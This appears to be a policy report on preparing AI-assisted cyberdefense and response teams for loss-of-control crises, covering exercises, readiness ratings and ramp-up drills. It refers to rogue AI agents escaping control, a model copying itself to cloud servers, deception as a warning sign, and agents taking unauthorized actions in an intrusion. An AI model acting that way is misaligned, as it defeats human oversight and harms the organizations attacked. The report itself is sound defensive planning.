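Setting up a way to approve defensive tools quickly seems to take longer than preparing to patch systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a guide for corporate heads of security, includes a draft timetable for companies that start at once. It allows 45 days to prepare for a continuous flow of patches, 90 days to inventory systems, and six months to set up a joint body of security, legal and engineering staff that can approve defensive tools quickly. The alliance warns that approval delays will slow every other measure until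 that body exists. It also admits that the timetable is aggressive and may prove unrealistic, so the order of the items is more useful than the dates.

The person who holds written authority also has to know when to use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An organization could fill this gap with the five-level severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. *AI Loss of Control Risk* also lists seven warning signs, such as deception and secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The written order might let a duty manager isolate a single server at the second level and a whole site at the fourth.

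People may still hesitate to use an authority that could cause a blackout. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders will authorize emergency measures more readily if they know the harm is manageable. Each order should therefore include an estimate of the harm the shutdown would cause and how long recovery would take. Engineers should prepare these estimates in advance, because they probably could not do so during an emergency.

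### How to rank the jobs

Ee and Kraprayoon offer two ways to decide whom to help first, by reach or by consequences. Ranking by reach favors companies that run security or network services for thousands of customers, because a better tool there protects many organizations. Ranking by consequences favors energy, water, transport and communications, along with the military systems that control nuclear weapons. They also advise considering recovery time, since a power grid with good fail-safes may come back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

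A response team would also have to ask whether each job uses up its accelerators or its reviewers. Suppose the team has 10,000 accelerators and 40 reviewers who each check three reports a day. Searching shared libraries with half the accelerators would produce 240 reports a day, enough to occupy 80 reviewers. Tracing an intrusion at one utility might need 80 accelerators and three reviewers. If the team ranks jobs by results per accelerator, the library search could easily come first and leave nobody free for the utilities. Ranking by results per reviewer puts the tracing first, and the library search can then use whatever reviewers remain.

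The list should also include jobs that make sense whoever the attacker is, because officials may not know for a week. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the research organization RAND in which players put three measures in this category: hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Isolating data centers could disconnect the defenders' own chips, so somebody has to record which data centers the response team is using and check those first.

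### What the RAND players asked for

The exercises tested a situation close to the one in which governments would mobilize compute. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times with a total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, the United States suffered a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

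The players wanted a way to analyze unfamiliar AI systems quickly, and many thought this would require partnerships with AI companies, where most of the talent works. They wanted a response plan written before the crisis and doubted that the United States had one. In every run, at least some of them asked for a playbook for developing and deploying AI for cyberdefense at short notice. That request is the closest the exercises came to the question of mobilized compute, and the players treated the playbook as something officials should have worked out in advance.

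Games like this are better for collecting requests than for testing them, and because nobody in the exercises had the playbook, they don't show whether it would have helped. Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who might behave differently from officials. Many players thought the rogue agents had spread so far by the second round that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Gruetzemacher separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, which means limiting what an AI could attack. A prepared response team would be most useful in the costly cases.

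One group of players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks. The agency therefore needs a backup way to contact the people on its roster, or a place where they all go if the phones don't work.

### A Warp Speed program for cyberdefense

Ee and Kraprayoon have proposed the most detailed program for turning access to AI into working defenses. It began with *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which advised AI developers to base each defender's access on its role and the maturity of its security. The report also described a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", small coalitions of AI developers and organizations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. These coalitions would use AI to test and patch the software everyone else depends on. Project Glasswing later included all three organizations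 as partners.

In June 2026 they argued that such a force was not enough and asked for a cyber version of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines to the public. It would have three parts:

- Triage, which means choosing the sectors and the shared software to protect first.
- Translation, which means turning a general model into a tool that works in a particular hospital or water plant. Governments could pay for this directly, or promise to buy any tool that reaches a set standard, so that companies have a reason to build it.
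- Distribution, which means getting the tool installed and used. Governments would fund engineers who work inside the utility, as the software company Palantir does with its defense customers. A national service program could train more of them.

Market forces alone probably won't produce this preparation. Ee and Kraprayoon expect security vendors to neglect small, scattered customers such as port authorities, and warn that training skilled staff could take years even if ports raised salaries. They suggest that banks and pension funds help pay for the preparation, since these institutions would lose money if widely used software became unsafe.

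The comparison with vaccines fits preparation better than emergency response, because Moderna's vaccine took 340 days from design to authorization and a crisis may last two weeks. Ee and Kraprayoon are referring to the months between the first restricted release of a dangerous model and when attackers have something similar. They don't propose a way to measure whether a utility is ready, so officials could count the engineers sent and tools installed without learning whether anyone could use the tools during an attack.

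In November 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, also called for the federal government to build up incident response and readiness, one of three capacities it said the government needs to manage AI risks.

### How Mengesha and colleagues rate a government's readiness

A government that plans for only one kind of crisis can be unprepared for others. In October 2025, RAND published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as covering that threat in depth but no others. Similarly, Britain ranked an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

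Mengesha and colleagues start from what a government must be able to do. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute". They collected about 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. To avoid choosing only the dangers they already had in mind, they described each class along three yes-or-no dimensions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They cite as a warning an American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

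Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers, and the capability is cutting off its computing power. The rater finds the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know that it should act and could reach the target, and then answers five questions:

| Question | Scale | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the capability applicable? | Yes or no | Does the escape create a need to cut off servers? |
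| How effective is it? | 1 to 3 | Would the cutoff change the course of the crisis, or barely matter? |
| Is it necessary? | Yes or no | Would the response fail if nobody could do this? |
| What harm would it do to others? | 1 to 3 | Would other customers of the cloud company lose their services for an hour, or suffer for years? |
| Is it deployable? | Yes or no | Could a competent government manage it in time without having prepared? |

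A government can rank the measures in the finished table by several rules, depending on its priorities. It could favor measures that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or count only those that would decide the outcome. In the pilot, most rules gave nearly the same order, with the mobilization of institutions and joint international action at the top. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures, which put containing a model's deployment first. Containment met that rule in 32 percent of scenarios, and institutional mobilization met it in 4 percent. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment matters a great deal in a minority of them.

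The pilot covers 13 of the 65 capabilities, and all but one of them mostly needed preparation. The gap between what the government needed and what it could improvise was 62 percent in the loss-of-control scenarios, against 36 percent for cyberattacks. The worst loss-of-control scenario depended on 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all of them would work only 28 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, all of them would work 89 percent of the time. A government that is good at most of them could therefore still fail, and Mengesha and colleagues write that one with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

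That conclusion is probably too strong for the evidence. The figure of 12 is the highest for any scenario, and scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did. It also depends on a yes-or-no judgment about whether any substitute exists, and in a real crisis people often find partial ones. Two of the team's conventions probably also make the gap look larger. Raters assumed that the other capabilities needed to support each capability were missing, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team favored the more severe ones.

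The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say they do not hold their results strongly. No state has ever done most of these things, so the ratings are informed guesses. Another team would have chosen other scenarios. The ratings assume a generally competent government, and a real one might do worse. The method also doesn't tell a government when to act. The full table would need thousands of expert judgments, but the team has stopped at 13 because it is short of expert hours, the same kind of shortage that open-source maintainers face.

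They recommend two modest, inexpensive steps. Each kind of crisis should have a lead institution chosen in advance, and governments should check that their contacts with AI companies, vendors and allies still work. They cite a Chatham House study which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, officials built these networks of contacts after the crisis had begun.

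### Ramp-up time as the test

A preparation can be marked complete and still not work, so the program should be judged by its ramp-up time in unannounced drills. Organizers from outside the team hand over the login details for the chips and time how long the team takes to produce its first useful result. They define that result beforehand so that a trivial finding doesn't count. The drills have to be unannounced because a team that knows the date will have its best people awake and its passwords renewed. Attackers give no such notice, and the agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday.

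A government has shortened a delay like this before by measuring it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. Any official could write a warning, one agency sent it to every recipient at once, and it took precedence over other traffic. According to a declassified CIA report, the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the first year.

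Companies that can't yet run a drill could start by asking what their fastest security-driven change to live systems was in the past year. This question comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which asks for a real example instead of a policy statement. A company whose fastest change took three weeks should not expect to install an emergency fix in a day.

The right ramp-up time depends on how long the crisis lasts. By the ramp-up formula, a one-day delay in a 14-day crisis loses 7 percent of the possible output, a three-day delay loses 21 percent, and a ten-day delay loses 71 percent. Cutting the delay from 24 hours to 12 would add less than 4 percent, so once the delay is down to one day, most teams would gain more from extra reviewers than from shortening it further. Tracing an intrusion is an exception, because early results can stop the attacker. The targets below are proposals, each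 with its supporting evidence.

| Job | Target for the first useful result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an intrusion | 12 hours | The Hugging Face attack lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside the production systems for the last two and a half |
| Fixing a flaw in software the defender controls | 1 day | The contest systems wrote patches within hours, which leaves time for people to check them |
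| Fixing a flaw in someone else's software | 3 days | Maintainers have to agree and release the fix, and serious flaws have taken two weeks on average |
| Research on an existing test or replica | 3 days | Anthropic's research agents needed up to two days for each problem |

### One drill, hour by hour

In this invented drill, a national response team receives 2,000 accelerators, in 250 servers of eight. The organizers have copied an electricity company's systems and planted traces of an intrusion in the logs, including some false evidence. They have also hidden flaws in a library the company uses. The team has to investigate the intrusion and find the flaws. The useful result is canceling a password the intruder really stole for the first job, and a checked fix for one of the flaws for the second.

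| Time since handover | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | It is 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The organizers send the login details and phone the duty officer. |
| 0:15 | The duty officer opens the ranked list. Tracing the intrusion comes first and the library second. |
| 0:30 | Of 20 people on the roster, 13 have answered. Two of them are already working on an incident at their own companies. |
| 0:45 | A commercial model refuses to read the attack commands. The team starts copying its approved open-weight model from one storage machine to all 250 servers. |
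| 1:15 | An engineer sees that no server will have a complete copy for another two hours. She stops the transfer and sends the model to ten servers first, which takes six minutes. |
| 1:30 | The model is running. The team tries to open the company's logs, but its account expired in the spring. |
| 2:00 | The harness starts searching the library for flaws. |
| 5:00 | The company's engineer wakes up, sees the messages and renews the account. |
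| 5:45 | Agents report five stolen passwords. |
| 6:15 | A reviewer finds that two of the five are false evidence and confirms a third. The company's duty manager has written authority and cancels it. |
| 9:00 | The harness has filed 60 reports on the library. Reviewers have checked eight, and one is a planted flaw. |
| 20:00 | A fix for that flaw passes its tests, and a second reviewer approves it. |
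| 24:00 | The drill ends. The harness never used more than 400 accelerators, because it could not build more copies of the library at once. |

The ramp-up time was six and a quarter hours for the intrusion and 20 hours for the library, so both jobs met their targets. The expired account caused a delay of three and a half hours. With a working account, the team would have canceled the first password at 2:45. Sending the model to ten servers at the start would have saved another half hour.

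The compressed GLM-5.2 takes up 465 gigabytes, so 250 copies come to about 116,000 gigabytes. A single storage machine sending 100 gigabits a second needs 2.6 hours to deliver them, and if it sends to every server at the same rate, no server has a complete copy until the end. With ten times as many servers, the copying would have taken 26 hours. The team would probably not have found this mistake in a test on a single server.

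Doubling the number of accelerators would not have sped up either job, because at least 1,600 of the 2,000 were idle at any time. Before the next drill, the team should get the company to check the account every month, have servers pass copies of the model to one another, and add machines for building software. It should also take the two reviewers who were busy elsewhere off the list for that night's shift.

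Canceling a password in a replica can't lock real engineers out of a control room, so the duty manager had less reason to hesitate in the drill than in a real emergency. A few drills a year also provide little evidence about rare failures. A program could therefore rotate the emergencies it rehearses, including several serious breaches at once, a scenario the Cloud Security Alliance suggests.

### Paying for reviewers in quiet years

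The 160 people on the roster could check all 480 reports that the hypothetical production line produces each day. Employing them full time would cost about $32 million a year, so the program instead pays $1.6 million for ten days of training and drills. But reservists may be unavailable during a widespread attack, because their employers will want them too. Two utilities and a government agency could all be counting on the same engineer. The program can find out how many people are really available by phoning everyone on the same night, but it needs signed agreements with their employers to get them released.

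Tired reviewers are another problem. The Cloud Security Alliance advises security chiefs to request reserve staff and expect burnout, since companies can't quickly replace expertise that takes years to develop. It also suggests retraining engineers from other departments, which would add reviewers, though checking would be slower.

The whole program would cost roughly $50 million over ten years, and the crisis might never come. Budget officers tend to cut this kind of spending, and response teams are then left with outdated rosters. Giving the reserve useful work could help protect its funding. If each worked ten days a year, 160 reviewers could check 4,800 reports annually, nearly as many as Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers by November. Checking reports isn't the slowest step in getting open-source software fixed, so some reservists should write fixes with the maintainers instead.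 Maintainers have good reason to distrust an urgent patch from a stranger, and working together would let them get to know the reservists before a crisis.

### Why a stockpile goes out of date

A backup model approved in advance soon falls behind newer ones. If the best open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, as AISI estimated in July, a team that approves a new backup once a year could be 16 to 19 months behind when attacked. Approving one every quarter would limit the lag to 7 to 10 months, and the program's budget includes $80,000 a year for this. The lag matters more for finding flaws than for reading logs. GLM-5.2 read logs well enough for Hugging Face, but a weaker model may never find flaws that an attacker's stronger model can.

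Harnesses also decay. The AI Cyber Challenge systems won millions of dollars in prizes, but about seven months later most of them would not run outside the teams that had built them. Plans last longer but can become misleading. Mengesha and colleagues report that the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend agreeing in advance on which events should prompt a revision. For a backup model, one such event could be the release of an open-weight model that beats it by a set margin on the team's own tests.

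Daily use is a better way to keep systems current. A team that runs its harness on its own code every week will notice when a provider changes its service, and will switch models to get better results. The Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to require AI agents in all their security work, partly because it thinks voluntary programs don't overcome people's habits. However, a team that never runs more than 100 accelerators won't find the faults that appear at 10,000, so it still needs the large trials.

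Hospitals and water utilities don't have enough work to keep an AI security team busy every week. Most would do better to rely on a company that already monitors many such clients and uses the tools all day. This fits Ee and Kraprayoon's advice to start with defenders who have a wide reach, but an intruder who got into that company could reach all of its clients.

### The danger of prepared tools

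A model that doesn't refuse to read attack code may also write it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced cyber refusals because OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack. AISI reported in August 2026 on AI agents taking unauthorized actions. A response team with a model that handles attack code and a harness that confirms flaws by exploiting them has most of what an attacker needs, and its list of unfixed flaws would be even more valuable to a thief.

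The Cloud Security Alliance recommends blocking outgoing internet connections by default for the riskiest AI agents and giving them an independent emergency shutdown. Blocking connections hinders a tracing team little, since the logs and the model are already on its own machines. The program's test for an approved model runs with the internet disconnected, so it would also show whether the restriction interferes with the work. Agents that search open-source code may need outside connections to download and build it, so engineers should copy that code onto the isolated machines beforehand.

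Standing accounts at 20 organizations are harder to make safe, because anyone who stole the team's passwords could enter all of these utilities and hospitals. The accounts could stay switched off until two people activate them, and expire after a few days. But an expired account caused the longest delay in the invented drill. Each such safeguard adds to ramp-up time, and the drills would show by how much.

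Written authority can also do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world, and an emergency fix that skips the usual tests could do the same. An attacker might also fake an intrusion to make a utility shut itself down. Organizations could let duty managers act alone on anything they can reverse within an hour, such as canceling a password, and require a second signature for everything else.

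Drill results are also sensitive, because published ramp-up times would show attackers which utilities are slowest. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar worry about listing gaps in a government's abilities, but decided that the benefit was greater because an adversary could work out most of the gaps anyway. An adversary is less likely to work out that one hospital's account has expired, so organizers could publish sector averages and give each organization its own result privately. They also need a code word that means "this is not a drill", in case a real attack begins during one.
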